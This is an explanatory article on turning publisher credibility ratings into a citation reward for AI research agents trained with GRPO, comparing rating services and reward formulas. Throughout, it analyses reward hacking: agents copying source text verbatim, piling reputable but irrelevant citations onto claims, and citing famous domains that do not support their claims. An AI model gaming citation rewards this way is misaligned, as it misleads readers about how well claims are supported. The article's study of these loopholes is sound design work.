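# Publisher credibility ratings as a reward for the citations of AI research agents

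## How research agents are rewarded for citations, and who rates publishers

Publisher credibility ratings are scores that specialist organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) give to news outlets and other websites for accuracy, editorial practice and openness about who runs them. Readers, advertisers, technology platforms and academics use these scores. A newer proposal would use them to train AI research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and write an answer or report with citations. Developers already train many of these agents with a citation reward, the part of the training score that depends on the sources a report cites. This reward usually measures whether the cited text supports the claim attached to it, regardless of whether the text is true. Under the proposal, an agent would also receive a higher reward for citing a well-rated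 publisher than for citing a badly rated one.

### What a research agent does

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of a research agent built on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The code, data and reward are public. At each step the model can write out its reasoning, call a tool, attach a citation to a claim or give its final answer. The tools are a Google search that returns short extracts (snippets), a browser that returns the text of a page, and a search over scientific papers. Software adds each tool's output to the model's input, and the model continues until it writes its answer. Each citation encloses one claim and gives the identifier of a particular snippet, so anyone can compare the two.

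The model was first trained to imitate about 16,000 worked examples, which the team generated with stronger models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted some 9,000 questions and received a score for each report, and an algorithm adjusted its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody showed the model which page to open at this stage, so it learned which sources were worth citing only to the extent that the score depended on the sources it cited.

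The algorithm was a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a similar agent, uses it to compare eight attempts at the same question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of only four reports earns rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.16, so the best report gets a value of roughly +1.2, the worst −1.2 and the two in the middle zero. Training then makes the words of the best attempt, including its reasoning and search queries, more probable and those of the worst less probable.

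Only differences within the group count, so a quality on which all the reports score the same doesn't affect what the model learns. All the words in a report also share one value. If a report scores well overall, training reinforces everything in it, including any decision to rely on a poor website.

### A citation reward, step by step

Most of the reward for a report usually comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A second language model, the judge, applies them to the report. The citation reward is smaller, at 15% of the total in Dr.Credit and 20% in a third system, described in *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and trained from the same eight-billion-parameter base model. Shao and colleagues compute their citation reward as follows.

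1. A program extracts the claims from the report and records which snippet identifiers, if any, each claim carries.
2. The judge reads each cited claim next to its snippets and scores support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). This number is the claim's recall. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needed one: recall is 0 if it did and 1 if it did not.
3. The judge also decides whether the snippets are relevant to the claim. This is the claim's precision, either 1 or 0. A claim without a citation gets 1, because it brought in nothing irrelevant.
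4. The program combines recall r and precision p into F1 = 2rp / (r + p), which is 0 whenever either of them is 0, and averages F1 over all the claims.
5. A separate format score gives the fraction of cited identifiers that match a snippet in the agent's own search record. Invented identifiers lower it.
6. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the format score.

For example, suppose a report makes four claims. The first is fully supported by a relevant snippet (F1 of 1), and the second is partially supported (F1 of 0.67). The third is a statistic with no citation (F1 of 0), and the fourth is a linking sentence that doesn't need one (F1 of 1). The average F1 is 0.67. If all the identifiers are genuine, the format score is 1 and the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.8.

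DeepRubric and Dr.Credit use the same structure, including the values 0.6 and 0.4. The largest change is in DeepRubric's format score, where Zhu and colleagues also reward spreading citations through the text and citing more distinct snippets, up to six.

The citation reward does not depend on whether the snippet is true. Suppose a supplement seller's website states that a spoonful of vinegar a day dissolves kidney stones within a week, and an agent copies the sentence into its report and cites the page. The judge finds full support and a relevant snippet, and the identifier is genuine, so the citation reward is 1.0, the maximum. A rival report on the same question cites a hospital's page and states the facts correctly, but adds a qualification that the snippet lacks. The judge finds only partial support, so the reward is 0.8. Based on this component alone, GRPO will push the model towards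 reports like the first.

The judges are instructed to check only whether a source supports a statement. In Dr.Credit, Zhu and colleagues tell the judge to use no outside knowledge and to assess entailment, "not writing quality or source authority". The instructions in DeepRubric describe full support as a case where the statement and snippet are almost identical, so a copied sentence would qualify. This design is practical because checking whether a statement is true would mean repeating the research, while checking support takes two short texts and one call to a judge, and the verdict does not depend on the judge's own knowledge.

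Agents learn to exploit the narrowness of such measures. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Shao and colleagues give the example of agents copying retrieved text verbatim to raise citation precision. To counter such habits, they have another model read batches of reports during training and write new negative criteria against the ones it finds. This can suppress copying as a style, but it may not catch a false statement in new wording, particularly where the retrieved pages repeat the same falsehood.

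The rubrics in all three systems offer some protection, because the judge scores specific factual content and a report loses marks for getting a required fact wrong. But a rubric covers only the points its author thought to include, and a long report makes many other claims. Dr.Credit also rewards individual page visits, and the judge of those visits may credit "a materially stronger source" for a fact already found, though the instructions include no way to measure strength.

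The usefulness of publisher ratings as a reward also depends on what the agent can search during training. DeepRubric (Zhu et al.) limited its agent to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers during reinforcement learning, and used live web search only for the final tests. Sites like the supplement seller's were therefore absent from training, and the ratings of the available sources would have differed little. DR Tulu and Dr.Credit trained their agents on the live web, where ratings would differ more.

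### The organisations that rate publishers

The proposed remedy needs a credibility score for each source, and existing services score domains. A domain is a site's registered web address, such as reuters.com. A domain rating is one credibility score that applies to every page on the domain, and a rating set is a collection of such ratings from one organisation or study. Raters differ in what their scores measure. The next section gives the formulas for using the score in the reward.

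NewsGuard employs journalists to assess news and information sites. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, an analyst checks each site against nine pass-or-fail criteria, contacts the publisher if the site seems likely to fail any of them, and passes a draft assessment to editors.

| NewsGuard criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or grossly misleading content | 22 |
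| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names those in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

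The points add up to 100, and NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. It used to show readers a red mark for sites below 60 and a green mark for the rest. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the exact score instead, and that analysts would still calculate it the same way.

The score combines accuracy with other good practices, and the total does not show how much each contributed. A site could pass the criteria on false content, responsible presentation and headlines, fail everything else, and score 50, which is unreliable. Another could fail on both false content and responsible presentation, pass the other seven criteria, and score exactly 60, which NewsGuard labels credible with exceptions. Such a site would probably fail on corrections too, so the case may be rare. Still, a reward based on the total would be higher for that site than for the one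 at 50. NewsGuard also sells the results for each criterion, so a buyer could instead use only the criteria about accuracy. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* says the collection covers more than 35,000 sources, including television and podcasts, and lists AI providers among its users.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) covers fewer outlets and rates them differently. Its *Methodology* (August 2026 version) sets out a factual reporting score from 0 to 10, where lower is better. Failed fact checks make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25%, and one-sidedness or omission 10%. In the site's example, an outlet with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 on those components gets 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which falls in the Mixed range (4.5 to 6.4). The better labels are Mostly Factual (2.0 to 4.4), High (0.1 to 1.9) and Very High (exactly 0), and the worse ones are Low and Very Low.

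The largest component adds one mark, up to ten, for each uncorrected failed fact check or documented case of misinformation in the past five years. An outlet with ten or more failures and perfect marks elsewhere would therefore score 4.0 and be rated Mostly Factual, unless the editors moved it to one of their separate categories for questionable or conspiracy sites. The count also puts large outlets at a disadvantage, because they publish more and attract more checking. MBFC's published formula does not adjust for this, but the *Consensus Credibility Scores* from Science Feedback, a non-profit that organises fact checks by scientists, divide each domain's tally of misleading pages by its web traffic.

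MBFC publishes two ratings that a reward designer could use, one for factual reporting and one for credibility. The credibility rating gives up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of political bias, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for ten years of existence, and it deducts points for outlets in countries that restrict the press. A site with at least 6 points is rated High Credibility. An outlet with only Mixed factual reporting could reach 7 if it is politically neutral, popular and old, so the factual reporting rating looks like the better choice for a reward meant to discourage false claims.

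Even that rating is coarse. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that the data file, which covers 9,365 sources, contains the labels but not the underlying scores. According to *About This Data*, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) has put 5,228 of the 10,808 sources it has ever reviewed in one category, High. If every report in a GRPO group cites only sources from that category, the rating cannot help the model choose between those sources. The labels may also come from different methods, because the current method applies only to outlets that MBFC has reviewed or re-reviewed since January 2025.

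Ad Fontes Media, known for its chart of media bias, is the only one of these raters whose scores start from individual articles. According to its *Methodology*, staff pick articles that a site has displayed prominently over several news cycles. Three analysts, who describe themselves as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, read each article and score it independently, then discuss the differences in their scores. If large differences remain, a second panel rates the article. The article's score is the average of the analysts' scores. The source's score is a weighted average of its article scores, with low-quality and highly biased articles counting for more, though the exact weights are a trade secret.

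Ad Fontes Media's reliability scale runs from 0 to 64, in eight categories of eight units each, according to its *White Paper* (2021). Scores above 36 are generally good. Ad Fontes Media's *FactCheck.org Bias and Reliability* gives that fact-checking site 46.28, so dividing its score by 64 would give a respected source only 0.72. Political bias is rated on a separate scale from −42 to +42, which a credibility reward can leave out. The company has rated over 94,600 articles and programmes from more than 4,770 sources, an average of about 20 per source, although the most popular outlets have several hundred each.

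The *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources*, published by Iffy.news, is a blocklist that the journalist Barrett Golding compiles from MBFC's data. He explains that a site must have a Low credibility rating and belong to MBFC's questionable or conspiracy categories. Until October 2022 he selected sites by factual reporting level instead. He says that political leaning plays no part. This is true of left and right as such, but MBFC's current definition of a questionable source includes "extreme bias" among the grounds, so bias can still affect which sites are listed. In an interview with RJI, a journalism institute, when the list had about 400 sites, Golding guessed that it included roughly 95% of the most active and profitable fake-news sites.

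A blocklist can lower the reward for citing a known offender, but it can't distinguish a national newspaper from an anonymous blog if neither is listed. It also can't serve as an independent check on MBFC, because it is based on MBFC's judgements. How far the independent raters agree with one another is a separate and important question.

### From the publisher to the page

Whichever set of ratings a designer picks, the proposal assumes that a publisher's record predicts the quality of the page an agent cites. There is a sensible case for this, since most web pages will never be fact-checked, but a publisher's habits are visible in advance. A newsroom that employs editors and corrects its mistakes ought to produce fewer false pages than one that does neither, and looking up a domain takes almost no effort. For the vinegar page, a low rating for the seller's site would have reduced the reward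 without anyone having to check the page's claims about kidney stones.

However, the raters gather their evidence at the level of the publisher, and they are fairly open about this. MBFC requires at least ten headlines and five full stories for a review, and tells researchers to use its ratings within their "source-level scope". Ad Fontes Media says that its samples are small but that it believes they are representative. A sample of prominent articles may well represent what a regular reader of the site sees, but a research agent arrives through a search query, often at an old or obscure page, and keeps the text that fits the claim it is making. If one page in a hundred on a site is wrong, the share of wrong pages among an agent's citations to that site could be much higher, because some queries are for unusual claims. Training may widen the gap, since rewarding a model for citing highly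 rated domains encourages it to find support for its claims on them, whatever the quality of the page.

For some sites, the raters themselves don't assume that one score applies to every page. NewsGuard gives no score to platforms that mainly host what users post. Science Feedback removed social media links from its page-level data because one score for such varied content "would be meaningless". Content from ordinary publishers also varies, though less. Science Feedback regards the BBC as generally trustworthy, but the BBC appears more than 100 times in its database of pages that fact-checkers and others have assessed. This is partly because the BBC publishes so much and partly because it sometimes features guests who are not bound by its editorial rules.

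## Turning a publisher rating into a reward: formulas and their consequences

The simplest way to turn publisher ratings into a reward is to look up the rating of each cited domain, average the ratings and add the average to the score for support. Each step involves a choice that can change which of two reports GRPO reinforces, even when the ratings stay the same.

Several research teams already score the publishers that AI systems cite, and three of them do so only to evaluate finished work. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades the reports of research agents, *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades reports on business questions, and *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the web pages that AI search products cite.

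Two other papers train on a source score, though neither trains a model that writes reports. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a fact-checking system for finding authoritative sources. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to choose the search tool for a query.

JADE uses its own tiers of domains, and the other four teams ask a language model to judge the source. None of the five takes its scores from NewsGuard, MBFC or another rating service, so their results are better evidence about the formulas than about professional ratings.

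### From a list of citations to one score

A program first reduces each cited address to its domain. DREAM, for example, turns the address of an article in *Nature* into nature.com. Keeping the last two parts of the domain name works in that case but would turn bbc.co.uk into co.uk, so the program needs a list of endings like co.uk. Subdomains are harder, because edition.cnn.com belongs to CNN, but a newsletter hosted on Substack belongs to its writer, and a page on a university's server may belong to a student. If the program cuts every address down to the main domain, the newsletter gets Substack's score and the student's page gets the university's. An archived copy of a newspaper article gets the archive's score unless the program recovers the original address. These errors may roughly cancel out in an evaluation, but they probably won't in training, because the agent will tend to find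 the addresses that score too high.

The program then counts either domains or citations. DREAM counts each domain once per report. Suppose a report cites a blog rated 0.2 ten times and Reuters, rated 1.0, once. Counting each domain once gives an average of 0.60, while counting each citation gives 0.27, which better reflects what the report relies on. But if every citation counts, an agent can raise its score by citing Reuters after every sentence that a Reuters snippet supports.

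Attaching several citations to one claim creates another loophole. In DR Tulu's reward, Shao and colleagues join all the snippets cited for a claim into one text before the judge reads it. An agent could take a statistic from the blog, cite the blog, and add a Reuters snippet on the same subject. The judge would still find full support in the combined text, and the relevance check might pass because the Reuters snippet is on topic. The average rating of the claim's sources would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, although the Reuters snippet added no support for the claim. A designer could prevent this by having the judge read each snippet separately and counting only the ratings of those that support the claim on their own, but this would require more calls to the judge.

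The next choice is how to combine the ratings. An average lets good sources offset bad ones, so three sources rated 1.0 and one rated 0.1 give 0.78. Taking the lowest rating instead gives 0.1, so a single bad citation greatly lowers the reward. That may suit medical or legal questions, but it also discourages citing, because an extra source can lower the minimum but never raise it.

JADE uses a weighted average in which the i-th source has a weight of 1/i. If Sᵢ is the score of the i-th source, the formula is:

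Q = Σ(Sᵢ × 1/i) / Σ(1/i)

Lin and colleagues treat the first source as the primary evidence, and in a report with four sources it carries 48% of the weight. If the four sources score 1.00, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 in that order, Q is 0.73, but in reverse order Q is 0.42. This weighting may be reasonable for grading reports whose writers did not know the formula. An agent rewarded this way would learn to cite an official source first, whatever the rest of the report relied on.

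### Domains without a rating

Rating sets cover mostly news, but research agents also cite many other kinds of sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), for example, found that MBFC's ratings covered only 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results pages. The score a designer gives to unrated domains could therefore affect the reward more than the ratings do.

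The PC1 score can illustrate this. Misinformation researchers derived this rating, which runs from 0 to 1, from several sets of expert ratings. Report A cites Reuters (1.00), the *New York Times* (0.86) and two official documents from unrated domains. Report B cites *USA Today* (0.90), the *Chicago Tribune* (0.87), the *Economist* (0.93) and the *Guardian* (0.75). Report C cites only Reuters. The table shows their average ratings under three treatments of unrated domains.

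| Report | Skip unrated domains | Count them as 0 | Count them as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two news organisations, two official documents | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| B: four newspapers and magazines | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| C: Reuters only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Report A beats B only if the program skips unrated domains. Yet A's unrated official documents could be the best sources in either report, such as a court's ruling or a statistical agency's figures. Counting them as 0 would teach an agent to replace them with newspaper accounts of the same facts or to drop them, because dropping them would raise A's score from 0.47 to 0.93. Counting them as 0.5 has a weaker version of the same effect.

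Skipping unrated domains removes that penalty, but a report that cites Reuters once and twenty anonymous blogs would then score 1.00. Replacing a decent newspaper with an unrated site can also raise a report's score. If report B replaced the *Guardian* with an unknown blog, its score would rise from 0.86 to 0.90. And if a report cites only unrated domains, there is no average to take, so the designer still needs a default.

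No single default solves this. Report A matches B's score only if each unrated domain counts for about 0.80, which is reasonable for a court but far too generous for a blog. Likewise, if neither the vinegar seller nor the hospital has a rating, any single default gives them the same score.

Designers can instead set defaults by type of site. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), an audit based on MBFC's ratings, left unrated domains out of its results but classified some other sources by hand. It treated government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed. If official documents were set at 1.0, report A would score about 0.97, well above B.

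SourceBench and JADE have similar rules. SourceBench tells its judge to give any .gov or .edu domain the maximum score of 5, which would include the student's page. JADE gives 1.00, its top score, to government and academic domains and to "first-party platforms" such as tiktok.com. Research firms and major news media get 0.75, and technology media and developer sites get 0.50. TikTok's high score makes some sense for JADE, whose questions come from people looking for products and suppliers and may require the platform's own sales data. In a general reward, though, any user's TikTok video would score higher than a *Wall Street Journal* article.

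The two systems differ more over unfamiliar sites. JADE gives them 0.25, its lowest score, so a learned society missing from its tiers scores no higher than a hoax site. SourceBench gives unknown sites 3 out of 5, content farms 2, and known scam or disinformation sites 1. SourceBench's scale looks better suited to a reward because an agent would lose more by citing a known bad site than by citing an unknown one.

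### How source scores behave in evaluations

DREAM avoids missing ratings by having its judge score every domain. The judge gives each one a whole number from 1 to 10 based on reputation, institutional backing and editorial standards. Government agencies and leading universities should get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The program divides the scores by ten and takes a plain average, which DREAM calls Domain Authoritativeness.

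Ben Avraham and colleagues applied it to three open-source research agents on three sets of questions. One of them, LangChain Open Deep Research, scored 85 out of 100 for the authority of its sources but only 16 for citation integrity, which combines how many claims have citations with how often the cited pages support them. The reputable sites it cited mostly did not support its claims. It also scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 45. Another, Smolagents Open Deep Research, scored 58 for accuracy but only 18 for authority.

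A high authority score can coexist with poor support and mediocre accuracy, so a reward would have to measure support and accuracy separately. These results don't show that reputable sources make reports less accurate, because the agents ran on different language models and Smolagents rarely cited anything, which seems to have lowered its authority score.

Scores can also depend on the judge model. On one benchmark, Smolagents scored 9 out of 100 for authority with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 61 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 with Kimi-K2.5. The lowest mark for any domain is 1 out of 10, so an average of 9 out of 100 is possible only if some reports counted as zero. The gap therefore probably comes more from whether the judge found any citations to score than from disagreement about publishers. For the LangChain agent, which cites often, all three judges gave scores between 85 and 86. Looking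 up publishers in a professional rating set would remove variation in the scoring itself, but a program would still have to find the citations reliably.

DREAM also tests false claims with matching citations. Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a page that appears to back it. As they replaced true claims with false ones, a benchmark that checks only whether the cited page supports the claim kept giving scores of about 100%. A publisher score would catch some of the false claims, such as one that cites a creationist site on dinosaurs. It would do little about others, such as one that cites the US National Institutes of Health and one that cites *Time* magazine.

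SourceBench gives some idea of how accurately a language model can apply such a scale. A judge model scores every cited page from 1 to 5 on eight items, including domain authority. On 45 pages that two graduate students also graded, the model's authority score differed from theirs by an average of 0.41 points. Jin and colleagues compared 12 AI models and search tools. GPT-5 averaged 4.74 for domain authority and the other eleven fell between 3.96 and 4.33, a range slightly smaller than the typical error on a single page. Averaging over hundreds of pages cancels much of the random error, so the comparison may still be sound. GRPO compares individual reports within a group, and each report may cite only a handful of domains, so averaging would cancel less of the error.

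Jin and colleagues conclude that the quality of sources strongly affects the quality of answers, but their evidence for domain authority is weak. They also tested nine of the systems on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. In the published averages for those nine, the correlation between domain authority and correct answers is about 0.7. It falls to about 0.1 without GPT-5, which is well ahead of the other systems on both measures.

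In JADE, Lin and colleagues tested seven models with and without a search tool, and all seven had higher source credibility without it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% without search and 45% with it. A model that can't search has to cite addresses from memory, and those are likely to be famous ones. Some of the scored addresses may also have come from JADE's own fact-checking agent, as the description of the scoring is unclear. If memory is the explanation, an agent could score well on publisher ratings by naming prominent sites it has never opened. DR Tulu's format score would guard against this because it checks identifiers against the agent's search record.

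### Two systems that train on a source score

ToE verifies claims such as statements by politicians. It breaks a claim into smaller ones where necessary, searches for evidence on each, and estimates two numbers between 0 and 1. Veracity is the probability that the claim is true. Reliability is how strongly the evidence collected so far supports that judgement, so it rates the evidence as a whole rather than a publisher.

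The part that learns by GRPO is a small neural network that chooses the next search. It has eight options: general web search, a search for counter-evidence, research papers, Wikipedia, social media, fact-checking sites, Reddit, or stopping. A language model writes the query. After each search, the network receives a reward with these terms:

- 1.0 times the gain in reliability
- 0.5 times the size of the change in veracity, in either direction
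- a small bonus for new pieces of evidence, up to four
- 0.1 for an authoritative source
- 0.2 for high reliability
- minus 0.01 for each search

If a search raises reliability from 0.55 to 0.70, moves veracity by 0.10 and finds an authoritative source, the reward is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.29, excluding the bonus for new evidence. Without an authoritative source it would be 0.19, so the 0.10 bonus for finding one raises the reward by about half.

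Source authority counts twice in the reward. Wang and colleagues base the bonus on a language model's label of whether each document comes from an official or authoritative source. They also train the reliability network to imitate a judge model that takes source authority into account, among other things. A prestigious source can therefore increase the reliability gain as well as earn the bonus. Neither the reliability gain nor the bonus depends on whether the final verdict is correct, and the veracity term rewards a change in judgment even if the change is for the worse.

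Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the reliability term. If the reliability estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the trained network's total information gain over T searches falls short of the best possible by at most 4Tε. ToE allows up to five searches per claim, and with five searches an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 2.0. Reliability only runs from 0 to 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The proof also leaves out the bonuses.

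On a set of false claims that AI had made more persuasive, ToE with DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the best rival method and 16% for the same model without search. But ToE differs from its rivals in many ways, and the only ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed) removed search tools and did not change the reward, so the contribution of the authoritative-source bonus is unknown.

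The ablation is still relevant to publisher ratings. ToE judged 80.0% of claims correctly with all its tools, 56.6% without Wikipedia and the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 63.3% without Twitter and Reddit. The first drop fits the idea that reputable sources help, but the second is almost as large. Wang and colleagues explain that public figures often make statements on social media first, so a post can be the best evidence of what someone said. A reward that steered an agent away from social media might lower its accuracy similarly. The percentages correspond to only 30 claims, however, so removing social media led to five fewer correct verdicts, and the drop could be partly chance.

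Kondapalli and colleagues train a 600-million-parameter model to send each query to one or more of 11 search tools, including ones for patents, finance and genomics. They train it with REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO. One part of the reward is for choosing suitable tools and search terms. The other is for the quality of the results, calculated as α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust, where trust is a judge model's score for source credibility. They do not give the value of α.

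The trained model beat two larger commercial models at finding relevant results, scoring 0.77 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.59 and 0.55. As with ToE, nobody tested a version without the trust term. The judge also graded the search results partly on source quality, so some of the model's advantage may come from being trained and tested on similar preferences.

### Combining the rating with support

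A designer who has one rating per report must still combine it with support. DeepRubric, by Zhu and colleagues, already uses a weighted sum as its citation reward, so 0.7 × support + 0.3 × rating would be a natural extension. The designer could also multiply the two, or use a gate that sets the reward equal to support if the rating is at least 0.4 and to zero otherwise.

Suppose a better-rated report has support of 0.6 and a rating of 1.0, and a better-supported report has support of 0.8 and a rating of 0.5. A third report has support of 0.9, but from publishers rated only 0.3. The table gives their rewards. The figures in brackets are the values GRPO would assign if these three reports were the whole group and nothing else counted.

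| Report (support, rating) | 0.7 × support + 0.3 × rating | Support × rating | Gate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better rated (0.6, 1.0) | 0.72 (+0.58) | 0.60 (+1.06) | 0.60 (+0.32) |
| Better supported (0.8, 0.5) | 0.71 (−1.15) | 0.40 (−0.14) | 0.80 (+0.80) |
| Poor publishers (0.9, 0.3) | 0.72 (+0.58) | 0.27 (−0.92) | 0 (−1.12) |

The weighted sum and the product both prefer the better-rated report to the better-supported one. The gate prefers the better-supported one.

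Under the weighted sum, an agent can trade support for rating at a fixed rate, with 0.1 of rating equivalent to about 0.04 of support. It will learn to improve whichever is easier, and adding "Reuters" to a search query is probably easier than writing claims that match their sources exactly. A report whose citations support nothing still gets 0.30 if they all point to Reuters, while a report with support of 0.4 from sites rated 0 gets 0.28. Lowering the weight on the rating from 0.30 to 0.28 would reverse this ranking.

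A gap of 0.01 produces large values in the table because GRPO divides by the spread within the group. In a real run the rubric scores would vary too, and their variation would far outweigh a gap that small. If the citation reward is 20% of the total, as in DeepRubric, a 30% share for the rating amounts to 6% of the total. Moving from a rating of 0.5 to 1.0 then adds only 0.03, which is less than the effect of a 0.04 difference in the rubric score. The rating would matter mostly when reports are otherwise about equal. Over thousands of groups, though, even a small preference can change an agent's habits if it is consistent.

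The product removes the reward for unsupported citations to famous sites, because zero support makes the reward zero. JADE similarly multiplies its reasoning and evidence scores so that strength in one cannot make up for failure in the other, although it keeps source credibility out of the final score. But when the rating is low, a product creates a strong incentive to raise it. Moving the better-supported report's claims to publishers rated 1.0 would double its reward, while perfect support would raise it by only a quarter. An agent might learn to leave out claims that only a specialist site covers. The product also makes the treatment of unrated domains critical. If they count as 0, a report based entirely on official documents gets no reward however well it cites them, and GRPO cannot distinguish it from a report that cites them badly.

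The gate trains an agent to stay above a minimum and then to concentrate on support. *MurkySky* (2025), a tool that tracks news on the social network Bluesky, uses a similar cut-off, dividing sources into reliable and unreliable at a NewsGuard score of 60. Above the minimum, the agent gains nothing by replacing a sound local newspaper with Reuters. This avoids most of the pressure towards a few famous publishers, but the ratings have no effect when every report in a group passes. When every report fails, they all get zero and the citation reward gives no guidance.

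A gate also means that a small difference near the cut-off can decide whether a report gets any reward. If unrated domains count as 0, report A passes with 0.47, but citing one more unrated official document would lower its average to 0.37 and lose it the whole reward. A gate on the average also won't stop an agent from relying on one terrible source among several good ones.

Applying the gate to each claim would reduce both problems. JADE already treats facts in a similar way. If a conclusion depends on a fact that fails verification, that conclusion scores zero and the rest of the report keeps its score. With publisher ratings, a claim would count as unsupported if its only backing came from a domain rated below the minimum. If a report made ten claims that its sources fully supported, but one relied only on such a domain, the report would score 0.9 for support, compared with 0 under a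 gate on its worst source. The agent would learn more from the per-claim gate because reports with one bad source would score higher than reports with five.

A designer could also reverse the order and give credit for the rating only when support is high enough. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar gate in a variant of GRPO for search agents, where only attempts that reach the correct final answer can earn the extra reward for well-cited reasoning. With publisher ratings, a report might need support of at least 0.7 to receive a bonus of 0.3 times its rating. The better-rated report in the table would then get no bonus and score 0.60, while the better-supported one would score 0.95. The report from poor publishers would score higher than both, at 0.99, so this version discourages agents from citing famous sites for claims those sites don't support but does much less to discourage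 citing bad sites.

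## Comparisons of rating sets: how far the raters agree

If every rating set ranked publishers in the same order, a designer could pick the cheapest. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. This team, which is not the one behind JADE, also produced the PC1 score. Their conclusion holds well for the difference between Reuters and a hoax site but less well for the difference between two respectable newspapers, which a reward would also turn into a number.

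### Six rating sets and one aggregate score

Lin and colleagues collected six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 domains, and rescaled each set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Four of the sets came from NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes Media and the Iffy index. Lasser and others had made the fifth by merging existing lists of problematic sites. In the sixth, eight professional fact-checkers rated how much they trusted each of 60 sites.

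| Rating set | Domains rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| Lasser's merged lists | 4,767 |
| MBFC | 3,216 |
| Iffy index | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media (free ratings only) | 283 |
| Fact-checkers | 60 |

The sets overlap less than their sizes suggest. NewsGuard and MBFC share 1,691 domains, about half of MBFC's list and a fifth of NewsGuard's. NewsGuard shares 264 domains with Ad Fontes and 44 with the fact-checkers. A correlation between two sets describes only the domains that both organisations rated, which are probably the better-known ones.

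Lin and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two raters' scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, or from 0.32 to 0.90 when based only on rank order. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC and NewsGuard as a reason to rely on MBFC's labels. That is strong agreement by the standards of human judgement, but either set accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the other (0.81² ≈ 0.66).

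Before merging the sets, the team filled in the missing scores, a step called imputation. The program starts by putting a provisional value in every empty cell. Then, for each set in turn, it uses the domains that the set covers to estimate how its scores relate to those in the other sets, and predicts the missing scores from that relation. It repeats this cycle so that later predictions build on better values. For example, if the fact-checkers never rated a magazine, the program estimates their score for it from their ratings of sites that MBFC and the other raters scored similarly to the magazine.

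Most of the completed table consists of such estimates. The fact-checkers rated 60 of the 11,520 domains, so more than 99% of their column is imputed. Iffy needed no imputation, but about 71% of the entries across the other five sets are imputed.

The second step, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of columns on which the domains differ most. If you plotted two raters' scores against each other, the points would form a long cloud rising from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is a domain's position along the length of that cloud. Each additional rater adds a dimension to the cloud. Lin and colleagues rescaled the position to run from 0 to 1 and called it PC1. PC1 explains 68% of the variance, so one number per domain captures about two-thirds of the differences in the table.

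The 68% probably overstates how far independent raters agree. The analysis used 16 columns from the six sources, and MBFC and Ad Fontes supplied four each: one for accuracy or reliability, one for lack of political bias, the average of those two, and the lower of the two. The last two are calculated from the first two, so some correlation among the columns was inevitable. Because the bias columns are included, PC1 also partly measures political neutrality, which is separate from accuracy.

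The imputation also favoured agreement, because the team generated several completed tables with different settings and kept the one with the highest average correlation between sources. The correlations in the completed table are therefore poor evidence that raters agree. The range of 0.32 to 0.86 is unaffected because it comes from the original ratings.

NewsGuard's terms forbid publishing aggregates that include its scores, so the public PC1 leaves them out. The other five sets together contain at most 9,714 domains, so only NewsGuard rated at least 1,800 of the 11,520. For those domains, the public score depends entirely on imputed values and on their absence from the Iffy list. A designer who downloads the file should identify these scores, because otherwise the reward would give an estimate for an obscure local site the same weight as an expert's rating.

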